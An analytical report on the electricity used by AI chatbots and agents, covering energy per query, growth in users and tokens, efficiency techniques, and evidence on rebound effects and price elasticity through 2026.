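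For a chatbot that also offers agents, the uncertainty about how much energy an agent task uses matters more than any remaining dispute about the energy used by text. At Bahi's figure of 150 Wh per task, one agent task for every hundred messages would add 1.5 Wh to the average message, which is more than the text uses. At 10 Wh per task, it would add only 0.1 Wh.

### The figures companies would need to publish

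Bahi's database has 132 estimates that give an energy value. Only seven of them, from two sources, cover accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines and building overhead. Only Google's estimate counts idle machines in full. Mistral, a French developer, published a life-cycle study of one of its models but gave emissions and water use instead of energy per reply.

Garland and Heneghan list what a provider should state with any figure: the lengths of input and output, whether the number is a mean or a median, the model and hardware, how busy the machines were, which parts of the system the provider counted, and how many model calls a user's message sets off. For agents, providers would also need to state the energy used to read from the cache and the share of tasks that succeed.

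The most useful disclosure would be the electricity one product used in a month, including idle machines and cooling, along with the number of messages it answered. Dividing the first by the second would give the mean energy per message. Separate totals for text and agents would show how much of the energy came from each. Google already calculates the average energy per prompt for every Gemini model and counts the prompts each one answers, so it could publish a mean for text prompts without measuring anything new.

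## How much people will use chatbots

OpenAI's last official count of ChatGPT messages, more than 2.5 billion a day, dates from mid-2025. Superlines' regularly updated *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists it as the latest. Anyone estimating chatbots' yearly energy use therefore multiplies an uncertain energy per query by a query count that is almost a year and a half old. Companies have published newer figures for users and tokens, but converting those into queries takes guesswork.

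### What the companies have reported

ChatGPT had about 50 million weekly users in 2023 and roughly a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The table adds figures for the time between and the months since. Those for November 2023 and November 2024 come from Chatterji and colleagues, those for 2025 from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, and the one for February 2026 from eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The Information reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users. Two months later OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The December figure comes from a press briefing that Bloomberg covered and DoNews relayed in *ChatGPT AI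 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 100 million | |
| November 2024 | almost 350 million | 21 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | 38 million |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | 50 million |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 21 million |
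| Late July 2026 | just under 1 billion | 20 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |
| Early December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | unclear, probably small |

ChatGPT's user growth slowed by more than half after October 2025. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes this to a backlash against GPT-5, released in August 2025, and to stronger competition. The jump of about 200 million users in the late summer of 2026 doesn't fit the months before and after it. OpenAI was promoting a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by early September, which may have drawn people in. A wider definition of a user could also explain the jump, and the published figures don't show which it was.

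The number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of users, at least until mid-2025. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025, a 5.8-fold increase. Weekly users rose about fourfold over roughly the same year, according to CNBC's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025), so the average user was sending about 45% more messages.

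Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to more than a billion a year later, according to company results reported in Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The results don't include figures for daily use or messages. Anthropic's Claude had only 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026 but was growing at about 640% a year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*.

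### Why the counts mislead

OpenAI counts people who used ChatGPT in a week, while Google counts people who used Gemini in a month, and the two measures can differ a lot. For example, a service that 100 million people use every day, another 300 million use once a week and another 600 million use once a month would have a billion monthly users, about 540 million weekly users and about 163 million daily users. So Gemini's billion and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion are further apart than they look. Many weekly users don't open ChatGPT on most days, which also helps explain why the average user sent only 3.7 messages a day in mid-2025.

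Chatterji and colleagues warn that their user counts include some people twice, such as those who have two accounts or who use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in. Their figures for 2023 and 2024 cover only people who had logged in, while the 700 million for July 2025 also includes people who hadn't, so some of the growth between them comes from the change in method.

People also use more than one chatbot. Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT in the following month, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by PYMNTS. Adding up the users of different chatbots would therefore count many people two or three times. This double counting mainly distorts estimates of how many people have yet to try a chatbot. It matters less for estimates of energy use, because a person who asks two chatbots the same question causes two replies.

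Another problem is that companies switch AI features on by default. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had about 2 billion monthly users in mid-2025 and more than 2.5 billion by Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Most of these people did not choose to use a language model; the summary appeared above the links when they searched. Generating each new summary takes electricity, but nobody typed a message to a chatbot, so whether to include it in a chatbot total is a matter of judgement.

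Finally, each company chooses its own definition of an active user and can change it. TechSpot noted that when OpenAI announced a billion active users on 31 July 2026, it did not say whether they were weekly or monthly. In September its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's "products", a broader category than ChatGPT, had more than a billion weekly users. Google based its own billion on how many people use the Gemini app across its ecosystem, according to Gulf News' *User surge comes as Google reshapes AI unit*, and outsiders can't easily tell how much a person has to do to be counted.

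The IEA says no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how deeply people use AI. It relies instead on providers' own reports that active users tripled over the year to early 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only 1.8-fold between the end of March 2025 and late February 2026, so either smaller services grew much faster or the providers were counting something else.

### Users, queries and tokens

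For energy, the number of users is only the first term in a longer product:

energy = users × queries per user × model calls per query × tokens per call × energy per token

The number of queries can grow faster than the number of users. Google (2025) reported that queries in the Gemini app tripled from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, while monthly users rose from 450 million to 650 million. The average user was therefore sending about twice as many queries.

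Requests that involve images or other media are also a growing share of use. They were 2% of ChatGPT's consumer messages in July 2024, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* now puts them at 7.8%, and at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. If all of the 7.8% produced an image at about 3.4 Wh, and the other messages used 0.34 Wh each, the average would be 0.58 Wh per message, about 70% more than for a text-only service. The true increase is smaller because the category includes people who upload a photograph and ask about it.

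Of the measures of use, tokens have grown the most relative to users. In November 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, and OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, handled 200 million tokens a minute. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, reported 800 million users and 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, an 8-fold increase in users and a 30-fold increase in API tokens. A few months later OpenAI reported 900 million users and more than 15 billion tokens a minute, so tokens had grown 2.5-fold while users grew by an eighth. Google's API tokens rose from 7 billion a minute to nearly 32 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Gemini's users rose by 54%.

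These API tokens come on top of ChatGPT's messages. If the model reads 500 tokens and writes 300 for each message, the 2.5 billion daily messages of mid-2025 come to 2 trillion tokens a day. The API's 6 billion tokens a minute come to 8.6 trillion a day. Some of the API traffic comes from other companies' chatbots and some involves no conversation, but OpenAI doesn't publish the split.

Token counts alone can't give a precise estimate of energy use, because the companies don't say how many of the tokens are input, how many come from the cache and how many are output, and these use very different amounts of energy. Google's 32 billion tokens a minute is 46 trillion a day. At the rates Simon Couch assumed for a coding agent, that traffic would use 0.66 TWh a year if every token came from the cache and 33 TWh if every token were output. Both extremes are unrealistic, and the true figure could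 be almost anywhere in between.

Energy use can keep rising after the number of users levels off. Suppose a chatbot's user count stays at one billion, but each user sends 50% more messages, each message triggers two model calls instead of one (about the ratio Garland and Heneghan expect by 2030), and each call handles twice as many tokens. The service then processes six times as many tokens, and its electricity use rises sixfold unless the energy per token falls.

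### Reasons to expect slower growth

ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about a fifth of the world's six billion adults, so there is room for more, though less in rich countries. In the United States, 54% of adults were using AI in January 2026, according to PYMNTS. That figure was up ten points in a single month, which looks more like survey noise than real growth. If every adult in the world sent ChatGPT 3.7 messages a day, the total would be about 22 billion, some five times what today's users would send at that rate, so new users alone can't raise it much further.

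Newcomers may also use ChatGPT less. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up earlier have consistently sent more messages than those who came later. They also found that use had risen among users from every sign-up period, but *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a press article about the study, described growth among long-term users as levelling off.

More recent data from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) suggest that people still use ChatGPT more over time. Six months after signing up, they send 50% more messages a day than in their first month. The sample covers accounts created since October 2025 and leaves out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days. OpenAI doesn't say whether people who later quit are counted as sending zero messages. If it dropped them, part of the 50% increase comes from light users quitting, which raises the average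 among those who remain.

In December 2026, more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users were paying, or about one in twelve, up from about 59 million of 900 million in February. The rest used it for free. Advertising supports free access, Friar writes, so growth in free use depends partly on how much advertisers will pay.

Companies can also limit what they offer for free. According to Rijo, in October 2026 Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite and kept the Flash and Pro models for paying users. Google gave no reason. The change doesn't limit how many messages people send, but it probably keeps down the energy each message uses.

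### Reasons to expect faster growth

Almost everything above assumes a person at a keyboard, but agents can work without one. Friar writes that OpenAI's research staff now use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agents' work if a workday is eight hours. Few offices will look like that soon, since these researchers are unusual and have cheap access to the best models. But Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already had more than 2 million weekly users in early 2026, a fivefold increase, and Google is bringing agents to its search engine next. Adding agents to a product with billions of users could greatly increase the number of model calls even if the number of users stayed the same.

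Chatbot use at work is still spreading gradually, which leaves more growth to come. In the year to June 2025, work-related messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages rose from 238 million to 1,911 million. Work messages grew more slowly, but consumer plans miss much of the use at work. OpenAI had 5 million paying business users in August 2025 and more than 9 million by February 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says that its usage statistics leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, and so probably underrepresent business and technical use. Business customers already brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. Business users are the most likely to give a model long documents and long tasks, so an extra user at work probably adds more to electricity use than an extra user at home.

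The number of people using chatbots will probably grow more slowly than it did in 2024 and 2025, but the number of model calls will probably keep growing quickly. This judgement is based on two or three years of data on products that change every few months.

### How earlier forecasts fared

OpenAI hoped to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that number about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). If growth was steady between October and February, ChatGPT had around 860 million weekly users at the end of 2025. That is 14% below the target, which is a small error for an energy estimate.

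An industry group's forecast was off by much more, in the other direction. It predicted that AI users worldwide would pass 378 million in 2025, but ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users by the end of March. Surfshark's *One ChatGPT query equals 7 sec of AC* (2026) then treated the 378 million as a count, compared it with a billion users in the first half of 2026, and concluded that the number had nearly tripled in a year. ChatGPT's own user figures roughly doubled over the same period.

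Extrapolating the growth in messages would also have given a wrong forecast. Another 5.8-fold rise would have taken ChatGPT to about 15 billion messages a day by June 2026. A billion users would have had to send an average of 15 each a day, four times as many as a year earlier, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they did.

Garland and Heneghan's university scenario for 2030 implies that messages grow by about 40% a year. It describes a university that has adopted AI throughout, so it is a high estimate for the world as a whole.

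### Volume against energy per query

The grid below multiplies three daily query volumes, for all chatbots together, by three values for the mean energy per query. A mean of 0.3 Wh is the usual figure for a typical text reply, and 1 Wh is near the top of the plausible range for the mean of a text service. The mean could reach 5 Wh only if some queries were agent tasks. If the other queries averaged 0.3 Wh, about one query in 11 would have to be an agent task at 50 Wh per task, or about one in 32 at 150 Wh.

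| Queries a day | 0.3 Wh per query | 1 Wh per query | 5 Wh per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.33 TWh a year | 1.1 TWh a year | 5.5 TWh a year |
| 10 billion | 1.1 TWh a year | 3.7 TWh a year | 18 TWh a year |
| 30 billion | 3.3 TWh a year | 11 TWh a year | 55 TWh a year |

The largest total is 167 times the smallest. Query volume varies by a factor of 10 and energy per query by a factor of nearly 17. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that are multiplied together, volume accounts for about 45% of the spread and energy per query for about 55%. Only the bottom-right corner exceeds the growth in energy use by AI-focused data centres in 2025, which was about 50 TWh.

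ChatGPT alone probably now receives more messages than the top row shows. At the mid-2025 rate of 3.7 messages each, its 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion a day, and if each now sends 45% more, the total is 6.4 billion. The measurement firm Comscore, whose figures Rijo quotes, estimated that ChatGPT handled half of the prompts that Americans sent to seven leading assistants in June 2026, down from 70% in January. If the same share held worldwide, all seven would now receive roughly 9 to 13 billion a day. That extrapolation is shaky because Comscore published no sample size or margin of error, and Americans' habits may not match those of people elsewhere. Still, the middle row seems to describe late 2026 best. At a mean of 0.5 to 1 Wh per message, it comes to about 1.8 to 3.7 TWh a year, before any large allowance for agents.

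Google announced in March 2025 that it handled 14 billion searches a day, somewhat more than the middle row. Answering each one with a chatbot at 1 Wh per answer would use 5.1 TWh a year, whereas the IEA estimates that all conventional internet searches use less than 4 TWh.

People typing are unlikely to produce the 30 billion queries a day in the bottom row. If every adult in the world sent as many messages as the average ChatGPT user did in 2025, the total would be 22 billion a day. Reaching 30 billion probably means that people send many more messages each, or that software sends a good part of them. The bottom-right corner is even less likely, because 30 billion queries at a mean of 5 Wh would include between 0.9 and 2.8 billion agent tasks a day. Higher volume also tends to mean less energy per query, because most queries come from free users, and companies have good reason to give them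 light models.

For late 2026, the energy per query is more uncertain than the number of queries. The number of queries is probably known to within a factor of two, but the mean energy per query could be anywhere from under 1 Wh to several Wh, depending on the share of agent tasks. For 2030, the number of queries is nearly as uncertain as the energy per query, because it depends on how many queries software will send.

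OpenAI could narrow the range most quickly by publishing a new daily message count. Chatterji and colleagues describe their totals as exact measurements of all consumer traffic, so OpenAI has the number. It now regularly releases data on what people use ChatGPT for and how countries rank by messages per person, but it reports growth only relative to a starting point and gives no current total. Google could publish the same count for Gemini and AI Overviews. It would help nearly as much to know what share of messages start an agent and what share of API tokens come from software with nobody waiting for the answer. The API counts would be far more useful if companies split them into fresh input, cached input and output.

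## Whether efficiency gains outrun growth in use

ChatGPT's messages rose 5.8-fold in the year to June 2025, while the IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. At face value, these figures mean that ChatGPT's text replies used about 40% less electricity at the end of that year than at the start. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. To some extent, the efficiency figures seem to overstate the gains, and people seem to be using the savings to do more and heavier work.

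### How engineers cut the energy of a reply

A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token it writes, so engineers save energy by having it fetch fewer or smaller weights, or produce more tokens per fetch.

The most direct way to save energy is to use a smaller model. Google makes its Flash and Flash-Lite models by distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that distillation cuts energy use by a factor of five to ten, and report that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as models three to five times their size.

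A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Much of the model consists of blocks called "experts", and a small built-in selector picks a few of them each time. According to Elsworth and colleagues, this can cut computation and data movement by a factor of 10 to 100. The unused blocks still take up memory, so the operator needs enough chips to hold the whole model and has to keep them busy to get the full benefit.

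Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to fetch but adds some rounding error. On Nvidia's H100, this raises output by 1.4 to 2.4 times. Oviedo and colleagues think formats below 8 bits could add another 1.5 to 3 times if the answers stay good enough.

With batching, the chip adds a token to many replies in the same pass and fetches the weights only once for all of them, though each user waits slightly longer. Small models finish a pass sooner, so an operator can put more requests in each batch before the delay becomes annoying.

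Without caching, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. For a 500-token prompt and a 300-token reply, it would process 194,850 tokens instead of 799.

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the large model accepts the first three of four guesses, it supplies the correct fourth token itself, so a single pass yields four tokens instead of one. This reportedly makes generation two to three times faster. Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate machines, each set up for its own phase, which multiplies output by 1.4 to 2.3.

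Routing sends easy questions to a small model and keeps the large one for hard questions. In tests cited by Oviedo and colleagues, routers kept 97% of the quality at a quarter to half the cost. Turning off reasoning for a question that doesn't need it can cut energy use by a factor of five or more.

New chips do more work for each unit of electricity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran the largest Llama model 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast as the H100, but they also draw more power, and SemiAnalysis puts the gain in arithmetic per watt at only 47% to 82%. The most efficient data centers, such as Google's, have little overhead left to cut. Older ones have more to gain, but a data center's cooling efficiency depends mostly on decisions made before construction, and the IEA expects inefficient sites to remain in use for years.

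### How fast the savings have come

The largest gain is at Google, where the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Elsworth and colleagues. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Together these explain a 32-fold reduction, so new chips or buildings can account for almost none of the gain.

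The comparison covers only text prompts in the Gemini app. It doesn't hold the questions or the quality of the answers constant, and it uses an unusual median, the average energy per prompt of whichever model answered the middle prompt. Suppose a heavy model uses 8 Wh per prompt and a light one uses 0.24 Wh. If the heavy model answers 60% of prompts one year and 40% the next, Google's median drops from 8 Wh to 0.24 Wh, a 33-fold fall, even though neither model has improved. The mean drops only from 4.9 Wh to 3.3 Wh. This is an extreme case, and Google certainly did improve its models, but outsiders can't tell how much of Google's 33-fold fall came from a change in which models answered the prompts.

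Google's energy use per prompt also started high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above de Vries's estimate of 2.9 Wh for early 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that month, is 0.3 Wh. Part of Google's gain therefore probably came from catching up with other companies, which it can't do again. Another 33-fold fall would take the median prompt to 0.007 Wh.

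The IEA's figure of at least tenfold a year covers AI tasks in general, but Google's result is part of the evidence for it, and the other rates in the IEA's report are slower. The IEA cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. (They measured the computing used in training, so this is an indirect guide to the cost of running a model.) Leading chips have improved by 30% to 40% a year per watt over the past decade. Together these give

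2.8 × 1.3 to 1.4 ≈ 3.7 to 4.0 times a year

For efficiency to improve tenfold a year, batching, caching and the other serving methods would have to add a further factor of about 2.5 every year. That may have been possible while operators were still learning to run large models, but a company that has already filled its batches can't gain much more from batching. A yearly gain closer to fourfold than tenfold seems a safer assumption for the next few years.

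Gains in chip efficiency are also slowing, because smaller transistors no longer bring the improvements they once did and moving data takes a growing share of the energy. Stacking memory on top of processors and replacing electrical links with optical ones could help, though the IEA doesn't expect optical links between chips before 2027 or 2028. But new chips are spreading through the industry very quickly, since the world's stock of AI chips about tripled during 2025.

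Oviedo and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much energy operators could still save with methods then in use somewhere or nearly ready for use. Their baseline of 0.31 Wh per query already assumes batching, caching and 8-bit weights.

| Source of savings | Plausible range | Median query if this were the only change | Cautious combination | Optimistic combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh | 2.5 | 4 |
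| Serving software and routing | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chips and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh | 1.5 | 2 |
| All three multiplied | 3.4 to 125 times | | 7.5 | 20 |

The savings multiply because each applies to whatever energy the others leave. Oviedo and colleagues don't use the extremes of 3.4 and 125 because some of the methods overlap. Distillation and routing, for example, both give a question to a smaller model, so their savings can't be fully multiplied. The researchers round their cautious result up and estimate an 8- to 20-fold reduction, which would bring the median query down to between 0.016 and 0.04 Wh. The cautious figure is more than double the 3.4 that the low ends of the ranges give, so the actual reduction could be smaller.

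At a rate of fourfold a year, the industry would use up an 8- to 20-fold saving in roughly 18 to 26 months, and some of that time has already passed. Further savings would have to come from methods that are still in the laboratory or that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why energy per user can still rise

All these rates describe the energy needed for a fixed task, such as answering a question as well as last year's model did, but users come to want better answers than that.

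Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business purchases through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models from different companies. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price buyers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept switching to better models. Input tokens stayed near $1 per million, and output tokens ranged from $2 to $4. The median token's score on an index of model ability rose from 0.30 to 0.44 that year. Since price is a rough guide to the computing behind a token, buyers probably used most of the year's savings to get better answers.

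*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) notes that these are list prices. Providers charge much less for cached text, so customers running agents may have paid less per token than the averages suggest.

The IEA observes that competition also leads companies to offer more capable models than most tasks need, so routing simple tasks to smaller models saves less energy in practice than it could.

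Longer replies and agents can quickly cancel efficiency gains. In one scenario from Oviedo and colleagues, efficiency gains more than halve the energy used by a billion ordinary queries, from 0.73 GWh a day. If one query in ten then becomes a long reasoning query, the total rises to 0.8 GWh a day, slightly more than before the gains.

Agents need an even smaller share of queries to have this effect. At Bahi's figures, an agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a short reply. Suppose every kind of task becomes ten times more efficient, and a user who used to send only short messages starts handing some of them to an agent. If a share s of the messages become agent tasks, energy use returns to its old level when

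(1 − s) + 440 × s = 10

which gives s = 2%, or one message in 49. At one in ten, the user would need four and a half times as much electricity as before the tenfold saving. Bahi's agent figure is very uncertain, but even at 50 times the energy of a short reply the break-even share would be only 18%.

According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), traffic from agents on OpenRouter overtook traffic from people around the start of February 2026, and an agent's request used about 15 times as many tokens as a person's.

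### When a saving raises the total

The changes described so far could have happened even if computing had not become cheaper. The rebound effect covers only the extra use caused by the lower cost. Whether it can push total energy use above its starting point depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

Let q be the energy per query and N the number of queries. Suppose that the cost of a query is proportional to q and that demand responds to cost with a constant elasticity e. Then, with k a constant,

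N = k × q^(−e)

Total energy E is the number of queries times the energy of each:

E = N × q = k × q^(1 − e)

When e is below 1, total energy falls as q falls. When e is exactly 1, extra use cancels the whole saving. When e is above 1, every efficiency gain raises total energy, which is the Jevons paradox. The table shows the effect of a tenfold gain, which multiplies queries by 10^e and total energy by 10^(e − 1).

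| Elasticity | Number of queries | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, electricity use falls by 68% instead of the 90% engineers might expect, so extra use cancels about a quarter of the expected saving.

The most doubtful assumption is that cost falls in proportion to energy use. At 0.31 Wh for a 300-token reply, a million output tokens use about 1 kWh, which costs around 10 cents at a typical industrial price. Buyers on OpenRouter paid $2 to $4 for them, so electricity was perhaps 3% to 5% of the price. If electricity was 5% of the price and a tenfold energy saving lowered only that part, the price would fall by 4.5%. Even at an elasticity of 1.3, use would rise by only 6%, and total energy use would fall by 89%. Total energy use would rise only if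 the elasticity were above about 50.

Cost follows energy fairly closely when the saving comes from software. If software doubles the number of tokens a server produces per second, the electricity and the share of the server's purchase price per token both fall by half. Distillation, batching and lower precision all work this way. Better cooling saves only electricity, and a new chip that needs half the energy may cost more to buy. The formula therefore best suits software gains, which Google says produced nearly all of its 33-fold fall.

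The formula also assumes that providers pass their savings on to customers, which often happens late or not at all. Demirer and colleagues found that the makers of closed models usually keep the launch price for as long as they sell the model. For simplicity, the formula also treats elasticity as constant over a tenfold change in price, although the first price cut may bring in many new users and the last one hardly any.

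Most chatbot users have free accounts and subscribers pay a flat fee, so sending one more message usually costs them nothing. Making replies cheaper to produce therefore can't increase use by lowering the price of a message. The rebound has to come through the companies, which may respond to lower costs by raising usage limits, offering free users a better model or adding AI to products whose users didn't ask for it. No study has estimated how strongly companies respond.

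### How much demand responds to price

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) makes the strongest claim for the Jevons paradox, that each tenfold cut in cost expands the market by more than ten times, so total energy use rises. This implies an elasticity above 1. The paper's example is the cheap model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, after which demand rose sharply, but an increase in use after one release doesn't give an estimate of the elasticity.

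*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, gives an estimate at the opposite extreme. Across models, it finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That would put the elasticity at about 0.05 to 0.07, but expensive models are mostly better, and people use them for their quality, which hides much of the effect of price.

Demirer and colleagues tried to remove this problem by comparing day-to-day use of the same open model across providers that charge different prices. Their elasticity was 0.55 without any adjustment for model quality, 1.08 with adjustments for the model, and 1.11 in the strictest version. They still conclude that the paradox is unlikely in the short run, because many customers who respond to a lower price are only switching providers, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore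 be smaller than 1.11, though nobody knows by how much. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to the cheapest provider automatically, so part of the measured response isn't a customer's decision.

Demand for ordinary cloud computing has been measured for longer. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) is about proposals to replace Bitcoin's mining calculations with useful ones. Hull and Sattath found that the change would raise electricity use if the price elasticity of demand for the useful work were above roughly 1. To judge whether it is, they collected estimates for rented cloud servers. One estimate for Amazon's service in 2013 is 1.2, and newer estimates are lower, at about 0.5 and between 0.63 and 0.94.

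| Estimate | Elasticity | Total energy after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI*, across models | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.11 to 0.12 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, no adjustment for quality | 0.55 | 0.35 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, same model, different providers | 1.08 to 1.11 | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Cloud servers, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| Cloud servers, newer studies | 0.5 to 0.94 | 0.32 to 0.87 times |

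The last column assumes that cost falls in proportion to energy. The estimates on either side of 1 are too close together to show whether efficiency gains outrun growth in use. The statistical error on the figure of 1.11 alone allows anything from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the change in total energy could be anywhere from halving to more than tripling.

A price cut in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. On 30 July, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI lowered Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%. The cut came after OpenAI made its serving systems more efficient, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported, though cheaper Chinese models were also putting pressure on the company. Efficiency may not explain the whole cut. OpenAI described some software changes that lowered the cost of serving the model by 20% and others that made token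 generation more than 15% more efficient, which together fall well short of 80%.

OpenRouter was already selling both models at half price and kept that discount, which brought the total discounts to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Taken alone, these increases imply price elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9, and customers spent more on both models.

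Most of that use, however, shifted from other models. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points, 5.3 of them taken from other companies and the rest from other OpenAI models. OpenAI's total volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which means that total use of the marketplace grew by only about a tenth. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a related model that stayed at full price, grew by 11% over the same weeks. The discounts moved much work to OpenAI but may have added very little to total use.

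### Growth that would have happened anyway

The prices of Luna and Terra doubled on 14 August, when OpenRouter's discount ended and OpenAI's own price cuts remained. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more of the two models than the average during the discount. Both models were only five weeks old and still attracting users. A rise in use after a price cut is therefore poor evidence of rebound without evidence of what use would have been at the old price.

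Rising total spending on AI, the fact people cite most often, has the same problem. Fortune (2026) linked this rise to the Jevons paradox in June. If only the price had changed, rising spending would prove an elasticity above 1. But models also improved, companies built new products with them, and many people tried them for the first time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in one year the number of queries rises tenfold and the energy per query falls tenfold, so total electricity use doesn't change. Whether the efficiency gain raised or lowered electricity use depends on the elasticity, which can't be worked out from these totals. If the elasticity is 0.5, lower cost explains only a 3.2-fold rise in queries, and the other 3.2-fold rise would have happened anyway. Without the efficiency gain, electricity use would have more than tripled. If the elasticity is 1.3, lower cost explains a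 20-fold rise, so queries would otherwise have halved, and the efficiency gain doubled electricity use.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, calls rebound one of the best-supported ways AI harms the environment. Some rebound almost certainly happens, since any elasticity above zero produces it. The claim that savings lead to a net increase in energy use is much stronger, and the estimates above don't establish it.

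Most of the recent growth in use seems to have causes other than price. Tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 5 trillion a week in spring 2025 to over 31 trillion by late May 2026, and for much of that time the average list price per token was flat. Demirer and colleagues found that the launch of a major new model rarely raised total use above its existing trend. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet their share of tokens fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. If customers had cared mainly about price, that share would have risen. But OpenRouter is one marketplace that was gaining customers, and its users are mostly programmers, so its growth can't be used to measure the growth of chatbots.

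A strong rebound is more plausible over several years than over a few weeks. Demirer and colleagues point out that companies take time to decide whether to use a language model, and some uses, such as agents that make hundreds of calls, would not exist at 2023 prices. An elasticity below 1 in the first month could be above 1 after three years, but the market is too young for anyone to have measured that.

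Company budgets make it less likely that growth in use will outrun efficiency gains. *Memory Scarcity* reports that about 60% of businesses say they are limiting their spending on AI. A company with a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1, because it spends whatever it saves on more tokens. Its use of AI would grow as fast as prices fell, and its electricity use would stay about the same.

The shortage of chips has a similar effect on the whole market. According to *There's not enough AI*, by the investor Tunguz, Google's chief executive said the company was still "supply constrained" in 2026, and Amazon's expects demand to exceed capacity through 2027. Prices of the best models have been rising. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. While customers are waiting for capacity, an efficiency gain lets the same chips serve more of them with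 about the same electricity use. Until supply catches up, total electricity use depends mainly on how many chips manufacturers can deliver.

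## Measured electricity use and the scenarios to 2030

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, to about 155 TWh, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

AI-focused data centres must have used about 103 TWh in 2024, so they account for about three quarters of the sector's growth, or some 52 of the 70 TWh added. Electricity use at all other data centres also grew, from about 312 to 330 TWh. That 6% rise is twice the growth rate of world electricity demand.

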